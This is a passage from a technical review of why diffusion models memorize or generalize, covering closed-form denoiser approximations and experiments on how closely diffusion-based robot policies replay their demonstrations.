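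A simplified calculation explains the proportional delay. When a network learns by gradient descent, we can often split its error into patterns that shrink independently, each as $e^{-\lambda\tau}$, where $\tau$ is training time. The rate $\lambda$ is larger when correcting the pattern lowers the loss more. Features shared by the whole distribution affect the loss at many examples, so their rates do not depend on $n$. To copy one example at low noise, the network must learn a correction that matters only close to that example. This correction affects about $1/n$ of the loss, so its rate is proportional to $1/n$ and learning it takes time proportional to $n$.

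For a broad class of simplified learners called kernel methods, Favero and colleagues derive a lower bound for the time needed to fit these local corrections:

$$\tau_{\text{mem}} \gtrsim \frac{n}{\sigma^{\nu}}.$$

The exponent $\nu$ depends on how smooth the learner's functions are. It equals 1 for a common idealization of neural networks, in which case halving the noise level doubles the bound. Bonnaire and colleagues derive the same dependence on $n$ for a two-layer network with a random, fixed first layer.

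Larger datasets delay copying even when the network sees each image just as often. Bonnaire and colleagues ensured equal exposure by using the entire dataset in every training step, and the delay was still proportional to the number of images. Fewer repetitions of each example may therefore not have been the main reason why the policies of Chew Chia and colleagues copied less with more data.

**Stopping training early to avoid copying leaves a network producing invalid outputs** when the dataset is too small to show how the data are structured. Favero and colleagues demonstrated this with strings from artificial grammars that have several levels of rules. For one grammar, a network needs about 4,096 examples to learn every rule. A network trained on 16,384 examples produced mostly valid new strings before it began copying, while one trained on 256 produced valid strings only by copying them.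 In a deeper grammar, a network with too few examples learned the local rules but never the rules for the whole string. A policy trained on too few demonstrations might similarly learn smooth short movements that do not complete the task, and its success rate could then rise only as it starts to copy.

### Fitting the exact score only near the training data

A network can also learn the exact score in some regions but not in others, which Song and colleagues call selective underfitting. Their larger networks fitted the exact score better near the training images but worse during generation. They found that samples leave the thin shells around the training images after only a few generation steps, and the training loss has almost no influence on the network's output outside those shells.

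In one test, researchers added noise to a training image and had a large network trained on ImageNet remove it. The network returned the original image as long as the noise was less than 80% of the way to pure noise. Such recovery does not prove memorization at every noise level, since Yi and colleagues' network nearly recovered held-out images from an equal mixture of image and noise. Recovery from heavier noise is stronger evidence of memorization, because much less of the original image remains visible.

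Song and colleagues then varied where the network learned the exact score, without changing the score itself. They computed the exact score for a small set of images and trained networks to match it. When the training inputs were noisy versions of those same images, as is standard, the networks generalized. When the inputs included noisy versions of many more images, but the target was still the exact score for the small set, the networks copied the small set. The result held for different architectures, so a network can apparently represent a copying function and still not learn it if the training inputs cover too little of the space.

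This explanation depends on the shells being thin, but they are thicker in lower dimensions. The length of Gaussian noise varies by about 1.3% around its typical value for a 32×32 colour image, and by about 12.5% for a Push-T chunk. Shells around action chunks are also more likely to overlap, so training covers more of the space that a policy passes through. Selective underfitting may therefore protect policies less against copying.

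It also limits what an auditor can learn from noised training data. Song and colleagues compared networks trained with and without REPA, a method that aligns a network's internal features with those of another image model and greatly improves image quality. The networks' outputs hardly differed on noised training images but differed much more on points visited during generation. An auditor who computed the residual only on noised training data would have missed most of the change.

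### The noise levels with the largest gap

The noise level at which a trained network differs most from the exact denoiser depends on whether the difference is measured in the score or in the predicted clean image. Favero and colleagues note that, near a training example, the difference between the empirical and population scores grows like $1/\sigma$ as the noise falls. A network that generalizes is therefore furthest from the exact empirical score at low noise, but the same gap measured in the predicted clean image shrinks in proportion to $\sigma$.

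The gap also shrinks at very high noise if there are no labels or observations, because both optima approach the average of the data. In clean-image units, it should therefore be largest at intermediate noise, near the level where the exact score starts to point towards a single training example. Measurements by Bertrand and colleagues fit this. On CIFAR-10, their trained networks' error had an early peak about 15% of the way from noise to data, where the noise is 5.7 times as strong as the image. The exact velocity also begins to point towards a single training image at roughly this point.

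For a policy with unique observations, the gap persists at high noise, as it did for the linear expert, so an auditor should include the first few denoising rounds.

### Explanations still in dispute

*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, May 2026) argues that the question of why large diffusion models do not memorize is "largely resolved". In Marion and Wu's view, copying takes a training time proportional to the size of the dataset, and large models stop training long before that. They want researchers to study what the models learn before copying begins. They also distinguish novelty (the output is not copied) from fidelity (the output matches the true distribution), which people often combine under "generalization". For example, a model that outputs pure noise has perfect novelty but no fidelity.

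To support this position, Marion and Wu trained networks of 3 to 201 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. They defined the start of memorization as the point where training and test losses separate, and the time to reach it was again proportional to the number of images. Larger networks began memorizing sooner but reached higher fidelity beforehand. More data also improved fidelity but delayed memorization. A simple ratio of network size to dataset size cannot account for both results.

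The proportional delay does not seem to explain everything. Gu and colleagues used the same number of passes for each dataset size, so larger datasets also got proportionally more training steps. Networks trained on 2,000 or 5,000 images made copies within 4,000 passes, but the network trained on all 50,000 made none even after 12,000. If the delay were the only cause, copying should have begun after about the same number of passes in every case. One possible reason for the difference is that, as Marion and Wu observed, copying also spreads more slowly in larger datasets once it has started. Another is limited capacity, since Bonnaire and colleagues expect that, above some dataset size, a given network cannot represent the exact score however long it trains.

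Researchers also disagree about how to measure training time. Favero and colleagues found that the number of steps before memorization hardly changed between small batches and the full dataset. In Marion and Wu's experiments, doubling the batch size halved that number. The first result suggests that an auditor should compare the number of training steps with the size of the dataset, while the second suggests that the number of passes through the data matters more. For a policy trained with unusually large batches, the two rules could give very different estimates of the risk of copying.

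Randomness in the training target is a less likely explanation. Each training step uses one clean example as the target instead of the exact average, and some researchers thought this randomness prevents copying. But when Bertrand and colleagues trained networks on the exact average, the networks generalized just as well or slightly better. However, George, Veiga and Macris found in *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features* that memorization in a simplified network depends on how many noisy versions of each example it trains on, as well as on the numbers of examples and features.

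The roles of architecture and learning rate are also unsettled. Kadkhodaie and colleagues emphasize the kinds of function that convolutional networks favour, but Song and colleagues made models switch from generalizing to copying without changing the architecture. According to Marion and Wu, an existing theory predicts that large learning rates prevent a network from settling at the exact score at the end of training. In their experiments, large learning rates improved fidelity much earlier, before memorization began, which that theory does not cover.

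Marion and Wu also found that in the middle of training, the generated images moved away from the true distribution and then came closer again, although the training loss was already low. None of the theories had predicted this. The distances to the training and test images changed together, so ordinary overfitting cannot be the cause. They looked for an explanation in the losses at different noise levels but found no clear pattern. The effect did not appear in similar experiments on ImageNet.

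These two distances stay almost equal throughout training, so comparing them cannot detect copying. A network that Bertrand and colleagues trained on 1,000 images scored well against test images while reproducing its training data. A policy could likewise produce a realistic overall distribution of actions by replaying its demonstrations, so an auditor has to compare individual actions with those in the demonstrations.

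## Formulas that predict how trained networks depart from the exact denoiser

Different networks depart from the exact denoiser in much the same way. In *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2025) compared four networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the exact denoiser for that dataset. Two were U-Nets, which consist mainly of convolutions, and two were transformers. All four came close to the exact denoiser at low and high noise, but not at noise levels $\sigma$ between about 0.3 and 10 (pixel values run from −1 to 1). Around $\sigma = 3$, the networks' outputs resembled each other but not the exact denoiser's output.

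This error is regular enough that it should be predictable, and several groups have proposed formulas for it since 2023. An auditor could use such a formula as a more realistic baseline than the exact denoiser, because residuals against it would exclude the departures that are normal for any network.

The exact denoiser predicts the output of trained networks very badly, even though it is the optimum of their training loss. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, generated CIFAR-10 images from the same 1,000 random starts with a trained network and with the exact denoiser. They measured the match by $r^2$, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a constant guess at the mean. The exact denoiser scored −0.14, worse than a constant guess, while a second trained network scored 0.93 against the first.

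### Smoothing the exact score

At low noise, the exact denoiser jumps to the nearest training example. Scarvelis, Borde and Solomon (2023), in *Closed-Form Diffusion Models*, soften these jumps by averaging the exact score over several shifted copies of the noisy input. *Transformers as In-Context Samplers* (2026) describes the same rule in terms of the denoiser:

$$D_{\text{smooth}}(a,\sigma) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^M D^*(a + s\,u_m,\ \sigma).$$

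The shifts $u_m$ are random but stay the same throughout generation, and $s$ sets their size. When $s = 0$, the formula reduces to the exact denoiser.

At low noise, the exact denoiser maps each shifted copy to the training example nearest that copy, so the output is an average of $M$ examples, some of which may be the same. Scarvelis and colleagues prove that the smoothed score points towards a weighted combination of such averages, in which an average gets a large weight if its examples are tightly clustered and a small weight if they are far apart. Generation can therefore end between neighbouring examples instead of on one of them.

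For a robot, this is useful if the neighbouring actions are variations of one movement, but dangerous if they are alternatives. Suppose the stored actions are −1 (left) and +1 (right), and the four shifts are −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. If the noisy action is 0.3 when the noise is already low, the copy shifted by −0.6 goes to −1 and the other three go to +1. Their average is 0.5, and generation ends at that action, which nobody demonstrated. Smaller shifts make this less likely but also bring back the copying.

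Smoothing produces new images, but they differ from the ones that trained networks produce. Niedoba and colleagues generated images from the same starting points and measured their similarity using features from a model that detects copied pictures. On average, the smoothed formula's images had a similarity of 0.23 to the networks' images, compared with 0.34 for the exact denoiser's.

Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, smooth the data instead, by replacing each training example with a Gaussian cloud of width $\delta$. The exact denoiser for the blurred data is

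$$D_\delta(a,\sigma) = \frac{\delta^2 a + \sigma^2 D^*(a,\tilde\sigma)}{\tilde\sigma^2}, \qquad \tilde\sigma^2 = \sigma^2 + \delta^2.$$

This formula is the denoiser for an expert with several ways of acting, where each training example is one option and $\delta$ is the spread. Kaiser and Kollmann use it to explain why networks denoise training images better than held-out ones. In trained image networks, this gap was largest at intermediate noise and grew with training time and network size. The formula reproduces this pattern for points on a circle, where a smaller $\delta$ corresponds to longer training. However, it can only generate a training example plus random jitter, so it describes how far a network departs from the exact denoiser better than what that departure consists of.

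### Denoising through small windows

In a convolutional network, each output pixel depends on a limited window of input pixels, and the same rule applies at every position. Kamb and Ganguli, in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, derived the best denoiser that obeys these two restrictions. Each pixel's prediction becomes its mean given only the contents of its window. For pixel $j$ with window $\Omega_j$, this gives

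$$D_{\text{local}}(a,\sigma)_j = \sum_i w_{ij}\,A_{i,j}, \qquad w_{ij} = \text{softmax}_i\left(-\frac{\lVert a_{\Omega_j} - A_{i,\Omega_j}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The only change from the exact denoiser is that every pixel has its own weights. Distant pixels can therefore copy different training images.

The second restriction, shift-equivariance, means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. The sum then runs over windows at every position $k$ in every training image:

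$$D_{\text{shift}}(a,\sigma)_j = \sum_{i,k} w_{ik}^{(j)}\,A_{i,k}, \qquad w_{ik}^{(j)} = \text{softmax}_{i,k}\left(-\frac{\lVert a_{\Omega_j} - A_{i,\Omega_k}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

A patch from the top left of one training image can now appear at the bottom right of a new one. Without the windows, the best shift-equivariant denoiser could only generate shifted copies of whole training images. Most convolutional networks also pad the image with zeros, which reveals where the edges are. Kamb and Ganguli's main version therefore matches edge windows only with edge windows.

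They illustrate the result with a training set of one all-black and one all-white image. The exact denoiser can generate only those two images. With windows of 3×3 pixels, generation can end at any pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of its window, and the number of such patterns grows exponentially with image size.

Kamb and Ganguli measured trained networks' windows, which shrink as generation proceeds, and set the formula's window sizes to match. They then ran the formula and the networks from the same noise. The median $r^2$ between their outputs was 0.94 to 0.96 for the best-matching architecture on each of four image datasets. The formula also reproduced some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in generation the windows are less than about five pixels wide, so what is generated in one part of the image cannot depend on how many legs are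 already present elsewhere.

The match is weaker for networks with attention layers, which connect distant pixels directly. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, the shift-equivariant formula reached a median $r^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the exact denoiser. Where the formula produced a patchwork, the network often seemed to produce a recognizable object against a smoother background.

Niedoba and colleagues arrived at windows by measuring trained networks instead of analysing their architecture. They calculated how strongly each output pixel responded to each input pixel. At $\sigma = 0.03$, half of the total response came from a 3×3 square, and at $\sigma = 30$ from a 13×13 square. Their formula predicts whole patches and averages the predictions where patches overlap:

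$$D_{\text{patch}}(a,\sigma)_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{P \ni j}\mathbb{E}[A_j \mid a_P],$$

where $n_j$ is the number of patches $P$ that contain pixel $j$, and the expectation is over the training set.

They also suggest why a network might learn to denoise locally. At low noise, a small patch of a noised training image is enough to identify the image, so the local and exact predictions agree. At very high noise, both predictions are the average of all the training images. A network that denoises locally therefore has noticeably higher training loss than the exact denoiser only at intermediate noise, where the trained networks departed from it.

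The version with patch shapes adapted to the network's responses had a similarity of 0.55 to the networks' images, compared with 0.34 for the exact denoiser. Its samples often had the right subject and colours, but small errors midway through generation compounded into visible defects.

### Fitting a single bell curve

A much simpler formula ignores individual training examples and keeps only their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. It is the Gaussian expert's denoiser with both quantities estimated from the training data:

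$$D_{\text{Gauss}}(a,\sigma) = \mu + W(a-\mu), \qquad W = \Sigma\,(\Sigma + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}.$$

The matrix $W$ is the Wiener filter, the best linear denoiser for any data with this mean and covariance, Gaussian or not.

At high noise, the exact denoiser turns into the same formula. The weights of the training examples are then nearly equal, and expanding the softmax gives

$$w_i \approx \frac{1}{N}\left(1 + \frac{(a-\mu)\cdot(A_i-\mu)}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

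Averaging the examples with these weights gives $\mu + \Sigma(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$, which matches the Wiener filter's output when $\sigma^2$ is much larger than the variances in $\Sigma$.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models*, Wang and Vastola (2024) found that this linear formula accounts for most of the score of trained image networks at high noise, and that networks learn it early in training. Li, Dai and Qu (2024) also found strong correlations between trained networks and the Gaussian formula, according to Niedoba and colleagues. At lower noise, mixtures of several Gaussians fit better. Wang and Vastola showed that trained scores are closer to those of mixtures whose components vary along only a few directions than to the exact score of the training set.

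In the left-or-right example, the mean is 0 and the variance is 1, so the Gaussian formula returns $a/(1+\sigma^2)$. For $a = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 2$, this is 0.10, close to the exact value of 0.12. With the same $a$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the formula returns 0.40, while the exact denoiser returns 0.96. Actions generated with the formula follow a bell curve centred on 0, and 38% of them fall within 0.5 of the useless middle. A single Gaussian would therefore be a poor baseline for a policy that has to choose between routes, at least at low noise.

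The amount of data the formula needs depends on the dimension. *Generalization Dynamics of Linear Diffusion Models* (Merger and Goldt, 2026) analyses linear denoisers trained on $N$ examples in $d$ dimensions. If $N$ is smaller than $d$, some directions of variation are missing from the data, and the test loss is much larger than the training loss. If $N$ is larger, the gap between the generated distribution and the best Gaussian shrinks in proportion to $d/N$. A Push-T dataset contains far more than $d = 32$ action chunks, but a Gaussian fitted only to the chunks near one observation could easily have fewer than 32 independent examples, because neighbouring windows overlap.

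### Windows derived from correlations in the data

The rows of the Wiener filter show how much each output coordinate depends on each input coordinate. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues found in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (2025) that these dependencies are local for ordinary images, much like those of trained networks, even though the filter has no architecture.

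For example, suppose two consecutive steps of an action chunk each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The table gives the filter's weights for denoising the first step.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Weight of the first step | Weight of the second step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

At low noise, the first step's value is reliable and the neighbouring step adds almost nothing. As the noise rises, the neighbour becomes nearly as informative as the first step, and with more steps the window would spread further. Trained networks show the same widening, as do Kamb and Ganguli's calibrated windows, but here it follows from the data alone.

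Lukoianov and colleagues use the filter to choose the windows of the local formula, so that the weights for output coordinate $j$ become

$$w_{ij} = \text{softmax}_i\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_k q_{jk}\,(a_k - A_{i,k})^2\right), \qquad q_{jk} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |W_{jk}| > \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

after rescaling the rows of $W$, with a threshold $\tau$. These windows can have any shape. In their tests, the plain Wiener filter matched a trained network's images better than all the earlier modifications of the exact denoiser, and Lukoianov and colleagues obtained the best match of all by combining the two approaches in this way.

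### One framework for the window formulas

All the window formulas are weighted averages of training examples that differ in which coordinates they compare. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood combine them into one expression with several components, numbered $\ell$:

$$\hat\mu_\ell = \sum_i w_{i\ell}\,A_i, \qquad w_{i\ell} = \text{softmax}_i\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_k q_{\ell k}(a_k - A_{i,k})^2\right), \qquad D_j = \frac{\sum_\ell r_{\ell j}\,\hat\mu_{\ell,j}}{\sum_\ell r_{\ell j}}.$$

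The number $q_{\ell k}$ determines how much coordinate $k$ counts when component $\ell$ compares the noisy input with a training example. The number $r_{\ell j}$ determines how much component $\ell$ contributes to output coordinate $j$. The sum can also run over a different set of examples. With a single component and every $q$ and $r$ equal to 1, the formula gives the exact denoiser.

Earlier formulas used only zeros and ones for $q$ and $r$. The 2026 version allows any non-negative values and fits them to the outputs of a trained network. The researchers excluded from the fit the training images that had produced the noisy inputs, because the formula could otherwise have matched the network at low noise by returning the source image. Adding mirrored images and images generated by a diffusion model to the collection of examples helped at every noise level tested. Adding shifted and rotated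 images helped at low noise but could do harm at higher noise, where the windows are large enough to include an implausible layout.

The table compares the formulas' CIFAR-10 images with those of a trained network that nobody had used for the fitting.

| Method | $r^2$ (higher is better) | Mean squared error × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Second trained network | 0.93 | 1.51 |
| Exact denoiser | −0.14 | 17.90 |
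| Wiener filter | 0.72 | 5.45 |
| Local windows (Kamb and Ganguli) | 0.58 | 7.17 |
| Shift-equivariant windows (Kamb and Ganguli) | 0.66 | 6.10 |
| Adaptive patches (Niedoba and colleagues, 2025) | 0.67 | 4.18 |
| Windows from correlations (Lukoianov and colleagues) | 0.69 | 4.32 |
| Fitted weights plus generated images (2026) | 0.76 | 3.70 |

The two measures rank the formulas differently. The Wiener filter has a higher $r^2$ than all the earlier window formulas, but a larger squared error than the adaptive patches. On pictures of animal faces, its $r^2$ is also slightly higher than the fitted formula's (0.68 against 0.67). These scores are not comparable with those of Kamb and Ganguli, who reported a score of 0.48 for the exact denoiser on the same dataset when they tested a network with attention.

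The best formula's squared error is still about two and a half times the difference between two ordinary networks. An auditor who used it as a baseline for an image network would mostly be measuring the formula's mistakes. A second network trained on the same data would be a closer reference, but it would share any fault that comes from the data.

### Does locality come from the architecture or from the data?

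Kamb and Ganguli trace locality to the convolutional architecture. Some of their evidence comes from a ResNet and a U-Net trained on the same celebrity faces. The ResNet's windows could not exceed 17×17 pixels in a 32×32 image, while the U-Net's could cover the whole image, so it could infer each pixel's position. The shift-equivariant formula fitted the ResNet better, and the formula with fixed positions fitted the U-Net better. Since the data were the same, the difference must have come from the networks. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026), a later work, still derives the local formula from the constraints of a convolutional architecture.

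Lukoianov and colleagues trace this locality to correlations between pixels in the training data. The optimal linear denoiser is also local, even though it has no network architecture, and the patterns of dependence between pixels look completely different on specialized datasets. They also changed the pixel statistics of the training images, too slightly for anyone to see, and made trained networks depend on distant pixels in patterns they had chosen. The similar errors of U-Nets and transformers also support this explanation, since a transformer's attention layers can connect any two pixels.

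The intervention is the strongest evidence, because a fixed architectural preference for nearby pixels would have persisted after it. The architecture still limits which dependencies a network can learn. For example, a network with 17×17 windows can't use a correlation that spans 30 pixels, however strong it is. Within those limits, the data seem to determine which dependencies the network learns. A policy network that can relate every step of a 16-step chunk to every other step has hardly any such limit, so the correlations in the demonstrations should matter more.

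### Does noise in the training target cause generalization?

The formulas so far describe what networks learn without saying what stops them from learning the exact denoiser. Vastola (2025), in *Generalization Through Variance*, attributes much of the effect to randomness in the training target. In score units, that target is $(A - a)/\sigma^2$ for a single clean example $A$. For additive noise, its covariance at a given noisy input is

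$$C(a,\sigma) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}I + \nabla^2 \log p_\sigma(a) = \frac{\text{Cov}(A \mid a)}{\sigma^4}.$$

The target is therefore most random where several training examples could plausibly have produced the same noisy input. In the left-or-right example with $\sigma = 0.5$, the variance is 16 at the midpoint and 1.1 at $a = 0.5$.

Vastola then calculated how samples are generated on average over many training runs. To a good approximation, generation follows the networks' average score plus extra random noise, which is strongest in the same boundary regions. This noise pushes samples into the gaps between training examples. If the average score is exact, the calculation implies that generalization occurs only when this noise is present. The theory covers models without observations and mostly leaves out how learning unfolds.

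The main evidence against this idea is an experiment by Bertrand and colleagues, in which networks trained without the randomness generalized just as well. They also found that the random and exact targets give nearly the same loss for high-dimensional data, so there was little randomness to remove. For images, their experiment is more persuasive than the theory because it removed the supposed cause and generalization did not get worse.

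Low-dimensional data could behave differently, because several examples can have produced the same noisy input over a wider range of noise levels. But if each observation in a policy's training data is unique, $\text{Cov}(A \mid a, o)$ is zero at every noise level, so Vastola's mechanism has no randomness to act on. Some randomness could return if the network can't distinguish two nearby observations that have different actions, but neither work tests this case. Marion and Wu consider it unclear in general how limited capacity, architecture, the training procedure and other proposed causes interact.

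### From pixels to time steps

In an action chunk, neighbouring time steps are the closest counterpart to neighbouring pixels in an image. A local denoiser would predict each action mainly from the noisy actions just before and after it, and could join the start of one demonstration to the end of another.

Whether that is good depends on the task. Suppose one demonstration goes left for all 16 steps (−1 each time) and another goes right (+1). With windows of three steps, generation can produce any chunk in which every run of equal steps is at least two steps long. There are 1,220 such chunks, including one that starts left and swerves right halfway, which might hit the block. Wider windows at high noise would make such a swerve less likely, because they determine the route before the windows shrink.

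O'Mahoney, Yu and Havoutis (2025), in *Improving Trajectory Stitching with Flow Models*, studied locality in time with a flow-matching network that planned 64-step movements for a simulated robot arm. The training movements formed a cross, each connecting opposite sides. In the test, the network had to join parts of different movements to connect a start and a goal that were never paired in training. The researchers measured the squared error between the ends of the plan and the required start and goal.

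The experiments varied the architecture and how the network received the start and goal. The network either took both as extra inputs, which could influence every step, or filled in a plan whose first and last states were fixed to the start and goal.

| Architecture | Start and goal fixed in the plan | Start and goal as direct inputs |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net (local) | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Transformer (global) | 0.30 | 1.73 |

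The local architecture did better in both columns, but how the start and goal entered the network mattered more. O'Mahoney and colleagues explain that information about the whole movement makes a network more likely to reproduce whole training movements.

In this experiment, too, what the network could combine depended on the statistics of the data as well as the locality of the architecture. The U-Net's error of 0.16 came from demonstrations recorded with independent random noise on each joint of the arm. Without that noise, the same U-Net's error rose to 0.81, and with identical noise on all the joints it was 1.62. The researchers suggest that independent noise breaks up correlations between the joints that would otherwise tie the network to particular recordings.

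Other researchers instead want a network that can capture dependencies across a whole trajectory. *State-Covering Trajectory Stitching for Diffusion Planners* (2025) uses a transformer for its large window. A separate procedure joins short segments into new training data beforehand, so the planner has less need to combine them itself.

Local predictions also affect the symmetry test, which checks whether a network's output could be the gradient of some function. *Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning* (Sun, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) shows that joining local predictions into a long plan generally gives an update that is not the gradient of any log-density. The local formula generally isn't such a gradient either, because the influence of step 2 on the prediction for step 1 depends on the weights for step 1's window, while the reverse influence depends on the weights for step 2's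 window, and the two usually differ. A network that fails the symmetry test may therefore just be denoising locally.

For a policy, the parts of the observation that each action depends on may matter more. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) extends locality to such inputs, using networks that draw simple objects at requested positions. All the networks trained on images with one to three objects. A network that received the positions marked on a grid could draw up to seven objects, but one that received them as a list of coordinates failed beyond three. The first network's output at each pixel depended mainly on nearby requests, while the second's also depended on distant ones. When Bradley rebuilt the second network so that each pixel could use only nearby requests, it drew up to nine objects.

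The window formulas extend to policies in the same way. One could give every action step $j$ its own weights over both the noisy chunk and the observation:

$$w_{ij} = \text{softmax}_i\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_k q_{jk}(a_k - A_{i,k})^2 - \sum_m \frac{(o_m - o_{i,m})^2}{2h_{jm}^2}\right).$$

Here $h_{jm}$ is the bandwidth for observation feature $m$ at step $j$. When it is very large, the feature has essentially no effect on that step. If every $q_{jk} = 1$ and there is a single bandwidth, the formula reduces to the conditional formula from the section on finite demonstrations.

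These formulas have been measured to match trained networks only on images, and no comparison includes a robot policy. O'Mahoney and colleagues compared trained planners with each other, not with a closed-form denoiser. A first test could use an artificial expert like that of Chew Chia and colleagues. Because the expert's true distribution is known, a researcher could check whether a formula predicts a policy's output at new observations better than the exact denoiser does, and whether it still does when that output is wrong.

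## How closely trained robot policies follow their demonstrations

To check how closely trained robot policies follow their demonstrations, researchers have mostly measured the distance between generated and recorded action sequences instead of comparing denoisers. At a recorded observation, the empirical optimum would return the recorded sequence every time, while the population optimum would usually return one that only resembles it.

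He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, made this comparison with a real robot arm. They concluded that a diffusion policy trained on a small dataset works like a lookup table, finding the training image most similar to the current one and replaying the actions recorded with it. They also argued that this copying is why such policies perform well. Later work supports the first claim more strongly than the second.

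### Grasping a cup at 30 positions

The researchers spread 30 cup positions evenly over the workspace, leaving an empty square in the middle, and recorded one demonstration at each position, so the data contained no alternative movements for the same position. A person made the grasping movement while a motion-capture system tracked the hand and converted its motion into arm commands. The researchers then trained a diffusion policy with the standard code of Chi and colleagues, using images from a fixed camera and a camera on the robot's wrist.

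To measure copying, they compared each generated movement $\tau$ with the closest recorded movement, $\tau_1$, and the second-closest, $\tau_2$:

$$S = 1 - \frac{s(\tau, \tau_1)}{s(\tau_1, \tau_2)},$$

where $s$ is the average distance between matching points of two movements. An exact copy scores 1, and a movement halfway between the two recordings scores 0.5. If the recordings are 20 mm apart and the generated movement stays 2 mm from the closest one, the score is 0.9.

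A high score is good evidence of copying only when the cup is near the middle of a gap between training positions. Suppose that movements differ in proportion to the distance between cup positions. A policy that blended its demonstrations perfectly would then score about 0.3 with the cup at the centre of a square of four training positions, but would average 0.75 with the cup at random points on the line between two. A score of 0.75 is also the threshold at which a movement for a cup on this line would pass the one-third test that Gu and colleagues used for images.

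At the training positions, the policy reproduced the recorded movements almost exactly. The researchers then placed the cup midway between three or four training positions. The policy's output closely matched one of the neighbouring movements, whereas a policy that generalized should blend them. The policy also continued to produce movements that closely resembled recorded ones when the researchers moved the cup slowly across the empty square and when they moved it out of the fixed camera's view.

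The last test changed the scene but kept the cup at a training position. The researchers added objects such as a hammer or a roll of tape, altered the lighting, or replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog. Even with the cat or dog picture, the policy replayed a recorded grasp. When the images were unfamiliar, it tended to replay the same one or two recordings. The movement was right for the cup's position in five of seven altered scenes and belonged to a different position in the other two. The pictures replaced only the fixed camera's image, so the wrist camera may still have helped the policy choose a recording.

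The training loss does not constrain a network's output for a picture of a cat, so a network that had memorized every demonstration could still have produced erratic movements. The conditional formula for finite demonstrations, however, predicts a replay, because at zero noise it can output only stored chunks, and far from all the recorded observations it gives almost all the weight to the nearest one. The cup experiment thus suggests that the trained network resembles the formula even where the loss does not constrain its output.

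In a later version, He and colleagues added two simulated tasks with 196 training demonstrations each. The average score was 0.88 for moving a can and 0.82 for placing a square ring on a peg, and the generated movements were on average 2.0 mm and 4.4 mm from the demonstrations, respectively. Dividing these distances by one minus the score gives an estimated spacing between neighbouring demonstrations of only about 17 and 24 mm. These results are weaker evidence than the cup test because a policy that blended demonstrations this close together could also score fairly high.

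### Replacing the network with a lookup table

If the policy only retrieves recordings, a program that explicitly looks them up should perform as well. He et al. built such a program, called the Action Lookup Table. An image network converts the two camera images (and optionally the gripper's pose) into a short list of numbers. They trained it to give similar numbers to two altered versions of the same frame and dissimilar numbers to different frames. The program stores the numbers for every recorded frame. When the robot runs, the program finds the stored frame most similar to the current one and executes the actions that followed it. It can also flag unfamiliar images.

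They compared it with the diffusion policy and with a simpler search that compares images pixel by pixel. All three found the right demonstration when given the recorded observations.

| Method | Successful grasps at training positions | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 100% | 2.65 s |
| Action Lookup Table | 100% | 0.009 s |
| Pixel-by-pixel search | 63% | 0.09 s |

The lookup table also needed 45.5 MB of memory instead of 5.3 GB. The pixel search failed in more than a third of the real runs, although it had retrieved the right recording every time in the first test. A running robot never sees exactly the same images as those recorded, so performance depends on which images the program treats as similar. An auditor building a closed-form reference has the same problem when choosing a distance between observations.

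A lookup table can produce some behaviour that looks like generalization. On the project page for *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, the lookup table changes its movement when somebody moves the cup, because it retrieves a different recording for each new image. With several demonstrations per position, it can also return different movements for the same image.

These successes show that copying is enough for this task, but they do not show that the diffusion network relies on it. The success rates also come only from training positions. He and colleagues state that their similarity score measures whether a movement is a copy, not whether it is good.

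### Other policies trained on the same cups

The 2026 conference version, *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, added two other policies trained on the same demonstrations. ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) also predicts action chunks but does not use diffusion. GR00T is a large vision-language-action model, a robot policy that takes images and written instructions and has already learned from many other tasks. ACT blended neighbouring demonstrations but failed easily in unfamiliar scenes. GR00T also blended demonstrations but performed better in unfamiliar scenes. In slides for the same work, He, Sznaier Camps and colleagues (2026) describe GR00T's behaviour in those scenes as a mixture of blending and copying.

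Papernotes' *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, a summary of the conference version, gives these similarity scores:

| Test | Diffusion policy | ACT | GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scenes | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Distracting objects or images | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Cup moved across the empty square | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Cup moved out of range to the side | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Cup moved out of range to the back | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.75 |

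If these second-hand figures are right, the contrast between the policies is less clear than the text suggests. In the empty square, the diffusion policy's movements were on average about 30% of the way from one recording to the next, which is too far to call exact replay. GR00T scored slightly higher there. ACT's low scores show that it did not copy its demonstrations, but not that it blended them sensibly, since a bad movement that resembles no recording also scores low.

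GR00T generates actions by flow matching, so it is also a diffusion policy in the broad sense. Its different behaviour suggests that denoising alone does not cause copying, and that prior training matters. But GR00T also differs from the other policies in size and architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of prior training.

### One action for each observation

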